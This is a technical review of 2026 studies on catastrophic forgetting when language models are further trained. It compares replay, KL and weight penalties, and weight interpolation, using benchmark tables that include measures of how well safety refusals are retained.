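Language models usually learn first to predict the next word in a very large body of text (pre-training), and then to follow instructions, reason step by step, use tools and refuse harmful requests (post-training). Continued pre-training returns to next-word prediction, using text from a new field such as law or medicine. It suits an organisation with a large private archive, because the documents don't have to be rewritten as questions and answers first. Developers usually start from a model that has had no post-training, then post-train it afterwards. Starting from a post-trained model avoids repeating post-training, but continued pre-training may undo its effects.

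Further fine-tuning seems to harm post-trained skills the most. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) compares models before post-training, after it, and after further fine-tuning on new knowledge. Skills that post-training had barely changed, such as general knowledge, hardly declined. Instruction following, mathematics and coding declined most, with a drop of roughly 8 to 15 points on IFEval, a test of obeying explicit instructions. Across tasks, the gain from post-training correlated with the later loss at about 0.9. The paper concludes that fine-tuning moves a model back toward its pre-trained behaviour.

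One reason is that predicting the next word of a court judgment gives a model no practice in answering requests. *Off-Policy Merging Beats On-Policy Self-Distillation for Continual Learning* (2026) describes a less obvious one, using a model with two linear experts. Expert A holds the post-trained skill, expert B is for the new task, and a gate $g$ sets A's share of the output:

$$\hat y = g\,w_A^\top x + (1-g)\,w_B^\top x$$

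With squared error and a fixed gate, the gradient is $g(\hat y - y)x$ for expert A and $(1-g)(\hat y - y)x$ for expert B. Post-training on A makes the gate favour A even on inputs that belong to B. If $g$ on those inputs rises from 0.1 to 0.4, the same error changes expert A four times as much. The paper takes the shift in the gate from earlier work rather than deriving it, and real networks don't divide neatly into experts. But the model shows how post-training could make a network more prone to forgetting.

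### Thomson

In *Thomson*, Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026) adapted two of Alibaba's open-weight models, Qwen3.5-397B and Qwen3.6-35B, to legal, tax and news work at Thomson Reuters. The models have 397 and 35 billion parameters, and both were already post-trained.

The researchers first changed how the models respond on contested political topics, which produced versions called Snowdon. They then trained all the weights on 200 billion tokens of text and interpolated the result with the checkpoint from before this training. The parent in the interpolation was therefore presumably Snowdon, not the original Qwen. They followed this with preference training by DPO and reinforcement learning.

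The Snowdon step borrows the importance weights of EWC for an edit that needs no gradient training. The researchers found a direction $v$ in the model's internal activations that separates sensitive prompts from neutral ones, then edited the weights to remove a fraction $r$ of it. Many edits remove the same fraction. They chose the vector $b$ that minimises

$$\sum_i h_i b_i^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad v^\top b = -r$$

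where $h_i$ is the Fisher information of output coordinate $i$ plus a small constant. The solution makes $b_i$ proportional to $v_i/h_i$, so the edit falls mostly on coordinates that matter little to the model's predictions. If $v$ has two equal components and $h = (1, 9)$, the cost falls from $5r^2$ for the standard edit to $1.8r^2$.

For the same reduction in unwanted political responses, this method produced a KL divergence from the parent 51% to 80% lower than standard edits did. Some of that advantage may come from the search for edits, which used a broader measure of KL divergence than the baseline's search. After the edits, a round of DPO completed the change.

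### Training hard and merging conservatively

Before settling on interpolation, Chen and colleagues tried to limit forgetting during continued pre-training by using LoRA, lower learning rates and shorter runs. Each method preserved some general ability but weakened domain learning by a similar amount. After post-training, none of the models was better at either legal or general tasks than a model that had skipped continued pre-training.

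They then varied the learning rate (2×10⁻⁶, 5×10⁻⁶, 1×10⁻⁵ and 2×10⁻⁵), the token budget (20, 40, 100 and 200 billion) and the merge ratio (from 1:9 to 10:0, or α from 0.1 to 1) together. Each merged model received the same amount of post-training before the tests. The researchers plotted domain performance against general performance and coloured each point by training strength, their term for the product of learning rate and tokens, which varies by a factor of 100 across the sweep.

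The best trade-offs came from strong training followed by a "conservative" merge, which keeps less of the newly trained weights. These models scored higher on both axes than models trained with lower learning rates or on less text. When training was strong enough, the merged model also scored higher on both axes than a model without continued pre-training. The axes show averages of standardised scores, so they rank the models but don't show how many points of accuracy separate them.

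The learning rate that gave the lowest training loss also gave the best model after merging. A developer can therefore choose the learning rate by training loss alone and control forgetting with α.

The quadratic example suggests when strong training followed by a merge should work better than weak training. The choice is much like the one between interpolation and early stopping in that example, where interpolation did better only when the old task was most sensitive in the same direction as the new one. Thomson's training may have been close to that case because a third of its text was general material, so the training loss penalised many of the changes that would hurt general ability.

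Training strength is a rough measure, though. A run at the highest learning rate on 20 billion tokens has the same strength as one at the lowest rate on 200 billion, but the second run uses ten times as much text.

Interpolation also takes less compute to tune at this scale. Continued pre-training of the larger model occupied 128 GPUs for almost 12 days, or about 36,000 GPU-hours, and testing another anchoring penalty would mean repeating it. Testing another α requires only a new merge and another round of post-training. The first DPO stage of the final model took about 400 GPU-hours. If the sweep's post-training was of similar length, testing another α took about 1% of the compute needed to test another penalty.

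*Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap* (2026) also merges after continued pre-training, as Thomson does, to restore instruction following in medical models of 7 to 24 billion parameters. But merging doesn't always restore the abilities a heavily specialised model has lost. *Awakening the Sleeping Agent* (2026) studies Goedel-Prover-V2, a derivative of Qwen3-32B that writes proofs in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics. The prover had almost completely lost the ability to use tools, and interpolating it with its parent did not produce a model that was good at both proofs and tool use. Further training on Lean-specific examples of tool use restored the lost ability.

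### Thomson's other protections

Every run in the sweep already used replay as an anchor, so the sweep doesn't compare interpolation with anchoring. The training text was roughly one third proprietary documents, one third synthetic rewrites of them, and one third replay data (general web text, mathematics, code, other languages and a few instructions). The sweep therefore shows that merging helps on top of replay, but not what merging would achieve without it.

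The quality of the replayed text also mattered. In trials on smaller models, DatologyAI, which prepared the data, replaced publicly available replay text with its own selection. Coding scores rose by 5.4 points and scores on a medical reading test by 7.2.

Chen and colleagues don't report any runs that used L2-SP, EWC or a KL penalty during continued pre-training. LoRA and low learning rates are poor substitutes for these penalties because they restrict learning whether or not it damages old skills. A penalty might even have improved the merge, since other experiments have found that anchored updates merge better.

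Later training also restored skills that earlier stages had weakened. To do this, the first DPO stage included examples of mathematics, science, safety, instruction following and other languages. It raised multilingual scores by 9% and safety and values scores by 4.5%, but lowered coding scores by 3%. The final model's scores therefore reflect much more than the merge.

The scores for Snowdon help to separate the stages. Higher is better in every row.

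| Larger model | Qwen3.5-397B | Snowdon | Thomson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal average | 73.3 | 72.7 | 78.4 |
| Tax average | 81.9 | 79.3 | 85.1 |
| Instruction following | 85.6 | 87.3 | 91.4 |
| Mathematics | 94.9 | 95.5 | 94.0 |
| Coding | 43.9 | 40.9 | 39.9 |
| Factuality | 76.2 | 71.7 | 73.7 |
| Long documents | 53.0 | 74.6 | 75.3 |
| Adversarial safety tests | 95.9 | 78.8 | 93.4 |
| Robustness | 66.7 | 42.2 | 60.3 |

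Factuality fell by 2.5 points, although Chen and colleagues describe coding as the only area with mild forgetting. Most of the coding loss and all of the factuality loss appeared in Snowdon, before continued pre-training. From Snowdon to Thomson, coding fell by one point and factuality rose by two.

Most of the apparent improvement in untargeted skills comes from one category, long documents. The average over nine general categories rose from 73.5 for Qwen to 76.7 for Thomson, but without long documents it rose only from 76.0 to 76.9. The long-document score jumped by more than 21 points at the Snowdon step, which a small edit to the model's political responses is unlikely to have caused, and the smaller model's score didn't change at the same step. A fault in the test of the original Qwen seems more likely.

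The safety results are more worrying. Snowdon scored 17 points below Qwen on the adversarial tests, although in a separate check with the models' reasoning turned off, refusals of unsafe requests fell by only 0.8 points. Thomson recovered most of the loss, probably because of its later preference training and reinforcement learning. Interpolation is unlikely to be the reason if Snowdon was the parent, because it would have pulled the model toward the less safe version. The smaller Snowdon lost only 1.5 points on these tests, so a large loss was not inevitable.

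### Jupiter-N

*Jupiter-N Technical Report* (Drayson, 2026) describes further training of a parent model, NVIDIA's 120-billion-parameter Nemotron 3 Super, to add Welsh, knowledge of British culture and greater skill with command-line tools. Drayson used replay and LoRA, without merging. NVIDIA had published its training data, so Drayson could replay some of the original examples.

Jupiter-N's training was supervised fine-tuning on conversations, not continued pre-training on raw documents. It was also far smaller than Thomson's, with a mixture of about 0.7 billion tokens in total.

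| Data | Examples | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Command-line sessions | 30,000 | 595.9 million |
| Welsh conversations | 20,000 | 35.9 million |
| Welsh–English parliamentary and legal text | 37,500 | 9.8 million |
| British culture and the model's identity | 3,410 | 1.6 million |
| Replay of the parent's instruction-following data | 15,000 | 52.0 million |
| Replay generated by the parent | 10,260 | 16.6 million |

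For the self-generated replay, the parent answered chat and instruction-following prompts with step-by-step reasoning on for some and off for others, which was meant to preserve both modes. Replay made up 22% of the examples but 10% of the tokens. Its share of the tokens used in training may have been higher, because the command-line sessions averaged about 20,000 tokens and the training length was 2,048.

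| Test | Nemotron 3 Super | Jupiter-N |
|---|---|---|
| Command-line tasks | 43.6% | 52.7% |
| General knowledge in Welsh | 56.0% | 61.3% |
| School maths | 93.6% | 94.0% |
| Instruction following (IFEval), reasoning off | 79.9% | 81.0% |
| Instruction following (IFEval), reasoning on | 90.2% | 90.2% |
| Harmful agent tasks completed, reasoning off | 78.6% | 73.4% |
| Harmful agent tasks completed, reasoning on | 55.4% | 53.8% |

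None of these scores got worse, but they cover little of what the parent could do. School maths is the only general ability in the table that Drayson wasn't trying to improve, and some of the command-line sessions came from adapted maths problems. The command-line test has 55 tasks, so the 9-point gain is five more tasks solved.

Drayson trained the 120-billion-parameter model only with replay and did not try interpolation. A trial on a 4-billion-parameter Nemotron gives some idea of what replay contributed. Without self-generated replay, instruction following fell from 88.7% to 86.1% and school maths from 85.8% to 81.7%. With replay, instruction following fell only to 88.2%, but maths still fell to 81.1%. This result fits the idea that replay mainly protects the skills it covers, since the replayed prompts were about chat and instructions.

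Replay didn't always protect even that. In another series of trials, with reasoning off, a model trained with added synthetic Welsh conversations scored 37.5% on Welsh, compared with the parent's 29.3%, but 76.9% on instruction following, compared with 83.7%. Drayson then added the original instruction-following data to the final mixture. Other training settings also changed between the trials, so the differences can't be attributed to the data alone.

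### Replay and interpolation on the same text

Thede, Chen and colleagues (2026), some of whom also worked on Thomson, compared replay with interpolation directly in *Replay on Demand*. They continued the pre-training of base models on legal or German text, without replay and with several fixed proportions of replay data. They also interpolated the no-replay model with its parent. Because the parents had no post-training, the experiments measure only the loss of pre-trained abilities.

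For Nemotron-12B, the researchers replayed part of the model's own pre-training data. Alibaba has not released Qwen's pre-training data, so they used the Nemotron data instead.

In the table, new-text loss measures how well the model predicts unseen text in the new domain. The next column shows the rise in loss on general text. Accuracy lost is the average drop, in percentage points, over four groups of multiple-choice tests. Lower is better for all three.

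| Setting | Method | New-text loss | Rise in general loss | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law, Nemotron-12B | No replay | 0.972 | 0.553 | 12.2 |
| | 10% replay | 0.967 | 0.125 | 6.7 |
| | 20% replay | 0.970 | 0.082 | 5.5 |
| | 50% replay | 0.992 | 0.024 | 3.6 |
| | Interpolation, α = 0.8 | 0.970 | 0.390 | 6.4 |
| | Interpolation, α = 0.6 | 1.013 | 0.256 | 3.0 |
| | Replay on Demand | 0.967 | 0.071 | 4.9 |
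| German, Qwen3.5-9B | No replay | 1.793 | 0.420 | 10.8 |
| | 17% replay | 1.796 | 0.035 | 5.2 |
| | 32% replay | 1.807 | 0.019 | 3.9 |
| | 65% replay | 1.867 | 0.007 | 2.9 |
| | Interpolation, α = 0.8 | 1.809 | 0.292 | 5.1 |
| | Interpolation, α = 0.6 | 1.853 | 0.188 | 2.0 |
| | Replay on Demand | 1.790 | 0.028 | 6.1 |

Without replay, the models forgot a lot. Larger models forgot less, but size alone didn't prevent forgetting. After training on German, accuracy fell by 19.7 points for Qwen's 4-billion-parameter model, 10.8 for the 9-billion one and 9.1 for the 35-billion one.

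Replay looks far better than interpolation on general loss. On legal text, 20% replay and interpolation at α = 0.8 gave the same new-text loss, but interpolation raised general loss almost five times as much. The gap in accuracy was much smaller, at 5.5 points lost against 6.4. For Qwen on German, the model interpolated at α = 0.6 learned more and lost less accuracy than the one trained with 65% replay. Each experiment ran only once, so small differences may be noise.

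General loss probably flatters replay, because the test text comes from the same collection as the replayed text. A model can get better at predicting that collection without keeping the abilities its parent had. Thede and colleagues explain why this is a particular problem with substitute data. For a small movement $\Delta$ away from the parent, the change in loss on the replayed text is approximately

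$$g^\top\Delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\Delta^\top H\,\Delta$$

where $g$ is the gradient at the parent and $H$ is the curvature. On the parent's own pre-training data, $g$ is close to zero, so almost any movement raises the loss, and replay pulls the model back. On other text $g$ isn't zero, and the model can lower the loss by moving away from the parent. Thomson's replay had the same weakness, since its general text was not Qwen's original training data either. This may be part of the reason why merging helped there.

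The study's own method, Replay on Demand, adjusts the amount of replay during training. It scores each new passage by how far the model's loss exceeds that of a specialist already trained on the new domain, and each old passage by how far the model's loss has risen above the parent's. The model trains on the higher-scoring half of the pool. At the start, no old passage has a raised loss, so the model trains almost entirely on new text. By the end, replay makes up 19% to 32% of each batch.

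On legal text, general loss rose 43% less with the method than with 10% replay, at the same loss on the new text. But the method used replay for 21% of its training, and the rise was only 13% smaller than with 20% replay. Qwen trained on German lost more accuracy with the method than with 17% replay. The method's main benefit is that the developer doesn't have to choose a replay share in advance, but they must train the specialist first and score twice as many passages as the model trains on.

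To fix the problem with substitute data, Thede and colleagues suggest scoring old passages by the KL divergence from the parent's predictions. This divergence is zero for the parent itself on any text, so the model could not lower it by moving away from the parent. They did not try this because it requires the parent's probabilities at every token, while their method stores only one number per passage.

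## Teaching language models new text and facts: weight penalties, output penalties and replay

Thede and colleagues suggested, but did not try, comparing a model's predictions on old text with its parent's. Several studies from 2026 penalize differences between the two models' predictions while teaching the model new facts or a new type of text. Some also test penalties on changes to the weights, which helps to show what an anchor should hold fixed.

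### New facts that displace old ones

In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) sorted simple questions, such as which country a town is in, by whether the model Qwen2.5-1.5B could already answer them. They trained it on 8,000 facts it could already recall and 8,000 it couldn't, and kept a separate set of facts it could recall for testing.

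In the first epoch or two, the model learned the question format, and its accuracy on the held-out facts peaked at 93%. Accuracy then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the new facts. When the model trained only on known facts, accuracy stayed at about 96%, so the new facts caused the drop.

Their remedy, which they call self-distillation, is a KL penalty on the training questions. Its reference is a snapshot of the model after one epoch of training on known facts, rather than the parent. The table compares it with other methods, all using the same training questions.

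| Method | Held-out old facts | New facts |
|---|---|---|
| No anchor | 78.0% | 94.6% |
| Weight decay | 80.4% | 90.9% |
| L2 penalty toward a snapshot | 80.9% | 94.9% |
| EWC | 82.6% | 94.8% |
| LoRA | 83.4% | 94.8% |
| KL penalty toward a snapshot | 90.8% | 93.4% |

The KL penalty prevented most of the forgetting and reduced learning of new facts by about one point. A much stronger EWC penalty raised accuracy on old facts to 86.9%, but the model learned only 44.4% of the new ones. Training only the attention layers preserved 93.1% of the old facts, but the model learned almost no new ones.

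The researchers tuned the KL penalty more than some of the other methods. The L2 row uses one strength, chosen to make its gradients about as large as the KL penalty's, and they tried LoRA at only two ranks. Still, the gap is large, and Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B showed the same pattern. Their accuracy on old facts ended at about 85% without an anchor and 95% with the KL penalty.

### Why a small change in the weights can do so much damage

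Kaplan and colleagues explain the result with a simple model of memory. Each subject $x$ has a key $k_x$, the network's internal representation of it, and each answer $y$ has an output direction $u_y$. The memory is a matrix $W$ that adds up all the stored pairs, and the score of answer $y$ for subject $x$ is $u_y^\top W k_x$. One training step on a new subject $j$ with answer $a$ changes the matrix by

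$$\Delta W = \eta\,(u_a-\bar u)\,k_j^\top$$

where η is the learning rate and $\bar u$ is the average answer direction under the model's current prediction. For an old subject $h$, the score of answer $y$ then changes by

$$\eta\,\big[u_y^\top(u_a-\bar u)\big]\,\big[k_j^\top k_h\big]$$

The last factor is the overlap between the two keys. Teaching the model that Bergadena, an invented town, is in Greece also pushes it toward placing Milan in Greece, in proportion to how similar its representations of the two places are.

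Suppose the keys have length 1 and an overlap of 0.7. The smallest weight change that raises Greece's score for Bergadena by 1 also raises it for Milan by 0.7. An L2 penalty can shrink both increases, but their ratio stays at 0.7. A penalty on changes to Milan's scores instead pushes the update toward $k_{\text{Bergadena}} - 0.7\,k_{\text{Milan}}$, a direction that doesn't affect those scores. The weights then have to move 40% farther to raise Greece's score for Bergadena by the same amount. Keeping the weight change as small as possible therefore selects an update that interferes with Milan. This fits Oyama and colleagues' video model, whose weights moved almost as far with an output anchor as without one, but in a different direction.

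According to the paper, weight penalties protect all stored facts uniformly. This describes L2-SP well, but EWC gives more protection to weights that matter for old facts. EWC's weakness is more likely that it scores each weight separately. In the example, the safe direction leaves Milan unchanged because changes to several weights cancel out, which EWC's diagonal importance scores can't represent.

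To test the role of overlap, the researchers taught the model up to a million invented places. Some had names assembled from pieces of real names, and others had random identifiers. The model learned all of them. Accuracy on real places fell by 39 points after the model learned a million places with the assembled names, but never by more than 4 points with random identifiers. The researchers also tried four levels of similarity to real cities, with 10,000 places each. As the average similarity rose from 0.45 to 0.58, 0.64 and 0.71, forgetting rose from 2.1 points to 3.8, 7.2 and 10.3.

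An L2 penalty left forgetting near 10 points in this setting, and strengthening it reduced forgetting only by impairing new learning. A KL penalty restricted to the snapshot's 76 most probable tokens at each position cut forgetting to about 3 points, as the full penalty did. Restricting the penalty to 76 random tokens had no effect, so its benefit evidently comes from covering plausible competing answers.

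### What the KL penalty trades away

On a new fact, the penalty and the training loss want different answers. In the worst case, the snapshot is certain of a wrong one. For a single-token answer with one competitor, the settings that Kaplan and colleagues used balance when the new answer's probability $p$ satisfies

$$p + \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{p^2}{p^2+(1-p)^2} = 1$$

which gives $p \approx 0.63$. The model still picks the new answer, so its accuracy doesn't suffer, but it may be much less confident than an unanchored model. An application that relies on the model's probabilities would need to check this.

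The model learned new facts much more slowly and kept fewer old facts when the reference was the untouched parent than when it was any later snapshot tested. The parent had not yet learned the question format, so the penalty was partly holding the model back from learning the task itself.

The benefit was smaller on ordinary instruction data. The model's accuracy on old facts was 82.0% at the start. After fine-tuning on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a public collection of instructions and answers, it was 79.5% without an anchor and 85.2% with the KL penalty. The test had 229 questions, so the gap between the two methods is about 13 questions. Both methods produced answers of about the same quality.

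### Replaying text that the parent wrote

Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, have the parent write the text on which a KL penalty compares the two models. If $p_0$ is the parent's distribution over texts and $p_\theta$ the current model's, then

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_0\,\Vert\,p_\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_0}\big[-\log p_\theta(x)\big] + \text{constant}$$

Replaying text sampled from the parent with the ordinary next-token loss is a noisy version of a KL penalty, because the expected loss equals the KL divergence from the parent to the model being trained, plus a constant. Computing the KL divergence at each token reduces the noise, since it uses the parent's probability for every possible next token instead of only the token that was sampled.

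The researchers pre-trained a model with 205 million parameters on 30 billion tokens of educational web text, then fine-tuned it on 10 million tokens of mathematics. The model forgot least with a KL penalty, and text sampled from the parent worked as well as the real pre-training text. Next-token replay did only slightly worse. LoRA learned less than ordinary fine-tuning and forgot more.

They also taught Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to write Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware. When given only the marker that opens a text, instead of the user request a chat model normally expects, the model produced passages resembling web pages, papers and code. A KL penalty on these passages almost eliminated forgetting. So did a KL penalty on text from OLMo 3's public training data, which they used as a substitute for Llama's unpublished data. But next-token training on the same substitute text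 caused more forgetting than using no replay. This supports Thede and colleagues' suggestion to use the KL divergence when only substitute text is available.

Replay failed when the model had little spare capacity. Marek and colleagues pre-trained models with 6 million parameters, mostly on English, and fine-tuned them on Spanish. A model pre-trained on 20 tokens per parameter could improve at Spanish without getting worse at English, but one pre-trained on 17,000 tokens per parameter could not, and a stronger penalty only preserved more English at the expense of Spanish. The paper estimates that a model stores 2 to 4 bits per parameter, so a model this size can store at most about 3 megabytes. Interpolation couldn't remove this limit either, because the interpolated model has no more parameters than its parent.

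Kaplan and colleagues argue that capacity was not the main cause of forgetting in their experiment, and their million facts were a small load. Choosing among about 200 countries takes fewer than 8 bits, so the answers add up to about 8 million bits. By the same estimate, a model with 1.5 billion parameters could hold at least 3 billion bits. So interference can cause forgetting long before a model is full, though lack of space can also cause it when a model is nearly full.

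### The inputs on which the model imitates its parent

The Verilog experiment measured forgetting with three multiple-choice exams, which can miss most of the damage to a chat model. In *InstructReplay*, Shi, Kou and Zhou (2026) fine-tuned three chat models of 3 to 4 billion parameters on 9,600 questions and answers about either engineering or recent biomedical papers. On average, accuracy fell by 35 points on four tests that require a written answer, but by only 0.4 points on the multiple-choice exam MMLU.

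The training answers averaged about 30 tokens, and the models began to answer everything briefly. Their median response on an instruction-following test shrank from 190 words to 20. One model was asked to write a letter, in lowercase, urging a friend to vote. It wrote only one sentence and used a capital letter.

To prevent this, the parent generates answers to 9,600 general instructions once, before fine-tuning. The instructions cover instruction following, academic questions, mathematics, code and translation. During fine-tuning, a KL penalty keeps the model's predictions on these answers close to the parent's. The researchers also tried applying the penalty to other text and replacing it with next-token training.

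The table gives the change in each score, in percentage points, averaged over three models and two subjects. The last column is the gain on questions about the new facts.

| Replayed text and loss | Instructions | Maths | Reasoning | MMLU | Coding | New facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −44.9 | −28.0 | −36.0 | −0.4 | −30.5 | +15.2 |
| The new answers themselves, KL | −43.3 | −12.7 | −23.7 | +0.1 | −21.4 | +14.0 |
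| Parent's unprompted text, KL | −14.2 | −6.2 | −6.2 | −0.8 | −15.9 | +15.6 |
| Dataset's answers to instructions, next-token | −7.4 | −4.3 | −6.7 | −5.3 | −10.9 | +15.7 |
| Parent's answers to instructions, next-token | −4.0 | −0.3 | +0.8 | −0.9 | −5.7 | +15.0 |
| Parent's answers to instructions, KL | −2.6 | −0.2 | −0.7 | −1.3 | −1.0 | +15.5 |

The choice of text mattered far more than the choice between KL and next-token training. Unprompted text and answers to instructions can be compared fairly because both used the same number of tokens. But the new answers are short, so the penalty had only about a tenth as many tokens to act on, which may explain some of their poor result.

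Using the parent's own answers also mattered, because the dataset's answers came from elsewhere and training on them pulled the models toward another style. This shift lowered one model's MMLU score by 18 points after it had learned the engineering facts.

The next table compares the method with the other approaches in the paper. Forgetting is the average drop over the five general tests, counting any improvement as zero.

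| Method | New facts gained | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| No anchor | 15.2 | 28.1 |
| LoRA | 5.1 | 13.7 |
| Self-Rewrite: train on the parent's rewording of the answers | 12.7 | 11.5 |
| SDFT: train on the model's own responses | 8.5 | 14.2 |
| DFT: give some answer tokens more weight | 2.9 | 30.6 |
| RAFT: refine the answers and add distillation | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| KL on the new answers | 14.0 | 20.6 |
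| InstructReplay | 15.5 | 2.4 |

Shi and colleagues chose the replay weight using two of the six combinations of model and subject. On the other four, InstructReplay's score for new learning minus forgetting was still at least 5 points higher than the best rival's. They didn't tune every rival method as carefully, and the rivals didn't include L2-SP or EWC.

The general tests also resemble the replayed instructions, which included mathematics, code and instruction following. The result therefore shows only that replaying a broad set of instructions can protect the skills it covers. The paper did not test whether the same set would protect refusals of harmful requests.

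### Why KL on the new task worked in one study and not the other

Kaplan and colleagues preserved most old facts with a KL penalty on the new task's questions, while Shi and colleagues found that such a penalty did little to preserve general skills. Kaplan and colleagues tested old facts with short questions just like the training questions, half of which the model could already answer. The penalty therefore applied to answers similar to the ones they tested. Shi and colleagues applied the penalty to short factual answers but tested the model on long solutions, code and letters.

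The mathematics in *InstructReplay* makes this more precise. For a small weight change δ from the parent, the penalty is approximately

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H\,\delta, \qquad H = \mathbb{E}_{c}\big[J_c^\top\,(\mathrm{diag}(q_c)-q_c q_c^\top)\,J_c\big]$$

Here $c$ is a point in the replayed text, $q_c$ is the parent's distribution over the next token there, and $J_c$ describes how the logits change with each weight. A weight change that doesn't affect predictions on the replayed text adds nothing to the penalty, however much it changes the model's behavior on other text.

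The matrix $H$ is the full Fisher information for that text, whereas EWC uses only the diagonal of such a matrix. Close to the parent, an output penalty is therefore a weight penalty that accounts for how the weights interact. EWC also depends on which inputs are chosen, while L2-SP uses no inputs.

### Weight penalties at matched learning

This dependence on inputs probably explains why replay, EWC and L2-SP led to similar amounts of forgetting in Lin and Sun's comparison at similar new-task loss. The differences were no larger than the variation between training runs. Replay and EWC used only text from the new task, so there was little reason for them to beat L2-SP, whose penalty uses no data.

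Their own penalty did better, although it used the same few sequences as replay. It is a distillation anchor on internal features. If $Z_0$ and $Z_t$ are tables of the parent's and current model's last-layer features on those sequences, it adds

$$\lambda\left(1-\frac{\mathrm{Tr}(Z_0^\top Z_t)}{\lVert Z_0\rVert\,\lVert Z_t\rVert}\right)$$

The fraction is the cosine similarity between the two tables, so the penalty allows the features to grow or shrink together but resists changes in their arrangement.

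The advantage didn't carry over to every task. When Lin and Sun trained the same model on BBQ, a set of questions about social bias, forgetting was 0.179 with no anchor, 0.195 with their penalty and 0.241 with replay. Their penalty kept the features much closer to the parent's, but on two of the five old benchmarks the features had drifted a good deal without raising the loss much, and pulling them back made the loss worse. Keeping the features similar therefore helps only where the change in features is causing the damage. On Qwen3-8B, which forgot less to begin with, neither method made a clear difference.

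*Cross-Modal Forgetting and Transfer in Unified Multimodal Post-Training* (Colasurdo, Slobozhan and colleagues, 2026) compared five training objectives, including a KL penalty and L2-SP, on Janus-Pro-7B, a model that answers questions about images and also generates them. The researchers trained the model with LoRA to draw in an anime style, matching the size of the weight change across objectives. The model learned the style best with the KL penalty, and how well it learned differed by up to a factor of two between objectives. With all five, its other abilities stayed within measurement noise of the parent's.

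This favours KL for learning, but it doesn't show which method is better for retention, because there was no measurable forgetting to prevent. Models with matched weight changes can also differ in what they learned.

The KL penalty worked best at a moderate strength. The distance between the generated images and real ones in the target style was 0.100 at β = 0.25, compared with 0.155 with no penalty. At β = 1 the distance rose to 0.205, because the penalty kept the model too close to its parent to learn the style.

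### Two fine-tuning runs in a row

The damage appeared when Colasurdo and colleagues fine-tuned the model on Welsh text and then continued training the same LoRA weights on the anime style, with a KL penalty only on the image outputs. The table gives perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better.

| Model | Welsh | General English |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 40.7 | 13.7 |
| After Welsh | 9.6 | 12.2 |
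| After anime, KL on images only | 4,634 | 229.8 |
| After anime, KL on images and English text | 168.8 | 13.5 |

With the penalty on images only, the model could still draw but answered a text prompt with blank space. Lowering the learning rate to a fifth reduced but did not prevent the damage to Welsh, and the model learned much less of the style. Adding a KL penalty on English text restored English completely, and the model learned the style as well as before.

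Welsh remained four times worse than in the original model. The added penalty acted on English text, and its reference was the original model, which had little ability in Welsh. Keeping Welsh would presumably require applying the penalty to Welsh text, with the Welsh-trained model from the end of the first run as the reference. That model is also the natural parent for interpolation after the second run, because mixing in the original model would dilute the Welsh training.

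### What interpolation could recover

None of the tables in this section includes interpolation, but Kaplan and colleagues' memory model suggests when it would work. That model is linear in its weights, so interpolating the weights also interpolates the scores.

Suppose that before training, Greece scores 2 points below the leading answer for Bergadena and 4 points below Italy for Milan. Training raises Greece's score by 8 points for Bergadena and, with an overlap of 0.7, by 5.6 points for Milan, so the model now gets Bergadena right and Milan wrong. Interpolation multiplies both increases by α. Bergadena stays right if $8\alpha > 2$, and Milan becomes right again if $5.6\alpha < 4$, so any α between 0.25 and 0.71 gives both correct answers.

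This works because training continued well past the point where the new answer took the lead, so some of the update can be undone without losing that lead. But if Italy had led by only 1 at the start, α would have to be below 0.18 for Milan and above 0.25 for Bergadena, so no α would work. In general, if the overlap is $\rho$, the new answer starts $t$ behind and the old answer starts $m$ ahead, some α works only if $\rho t < m$. This limit doesn't apply to a penalty on Milan's outputs, because the penalty changes the direction of the update.

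Interpolation would therefore work worst on facts that the parent had learned only weakly, which are also the facts that fine-tuning damages most. On questions that Qwen2.5-1.5B answered correctly under some prompts but not others, accuracy fell from 64% to 43% without an anchor and to 58% with the KL penalty. The L2 penalty also gives little reason to expect interpolation to do well. It has the same limit in the two-fact example, and in the experiment it recovered only 3 points of accuracy on old facts, though the experiment used only one penalty strength.

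The shortened answers in *InstructReplay* pose a similar problem, because the model learns the new facts and the terse style together and interpolation weakens both. Replay can penalise the style on general instructions without penalising the facts. It is uncertain how much this matters in practice, because real networks are not linear memories. In Thede and colleagues' test on legal text, interpolation at α = 0.8 came fairly close to 20% replay on retained accuracy, but those models had no chat behaviour to lose.

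The compute that interpolation saves also matters less for small models. A biomedical InstructReplay run took at most 2.2 GPU-hours, so a developer who controls the training can try several replay weights, and can reuse the parent's answers for later subjects. Anyone who has only the finished weights and tries interpolation should include weakly known facts and long written answers in the tests.

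## Refusals lost in customisation: replay, penalties and repair of finished weights

A company that lets customers fine-tune its models controls the training but not the data, so it can add an anchor to every run. Alssum and colleagues tested several anchors for this situation. They first safety-trained LLaMA2-7B on 5,000 harmful prompts paired with refusals and 5,000 harmless but dangerous-looking prompts paired with helpful answers. They then fine-tuned this aligned parent on school maths, film-review sentiment or Python code.

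The replay methods drew on a small store of safety examples, 250 for maths and sentiment and 500 for code. EWC used safety data only to estimate which weights were important, and distillation of the last hidden state used only the customer's data. Each pair in the table gives the attack success rate and then the score on the new task, both in percent.

| Method | Maths | Sentiment | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
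| No anchor | 66.0 / 24.8 | 6.2 / 95.4 | 46.4 / 20.7 |
| EWC | 44.8 / 23.8 | 1.6 / 92.2 | 8.7 / 8.5 |
| MagMax (merging) | 16.0 / 22.8 | 2.2 / 90.4 | 9.3 / 14.6 |
| Hidden-state distillation | 2.7 / 20.4 | 2.1 / 94.5 | 4.3 / 18.9 |
| A-GEM | 0.9 / 22.6 | 1.6 / 95.4 | 0.4 / 20.7 |
| DER | 0.5 / 22.0 | 0.7 / 94.4 | 0.5 / 18.9 |

DER and A-GEM, the two methods that use stored safety examples, kept compliance below 2% on every task with little loss of task performance. The DER model solved 14 fewer of the 500 maths problems than the unanchored one, a gap that could be due to chance. EWC gave little protection after maths training. The table has only one setting per method, so adjusting the penalty strength for each task might have given better results.

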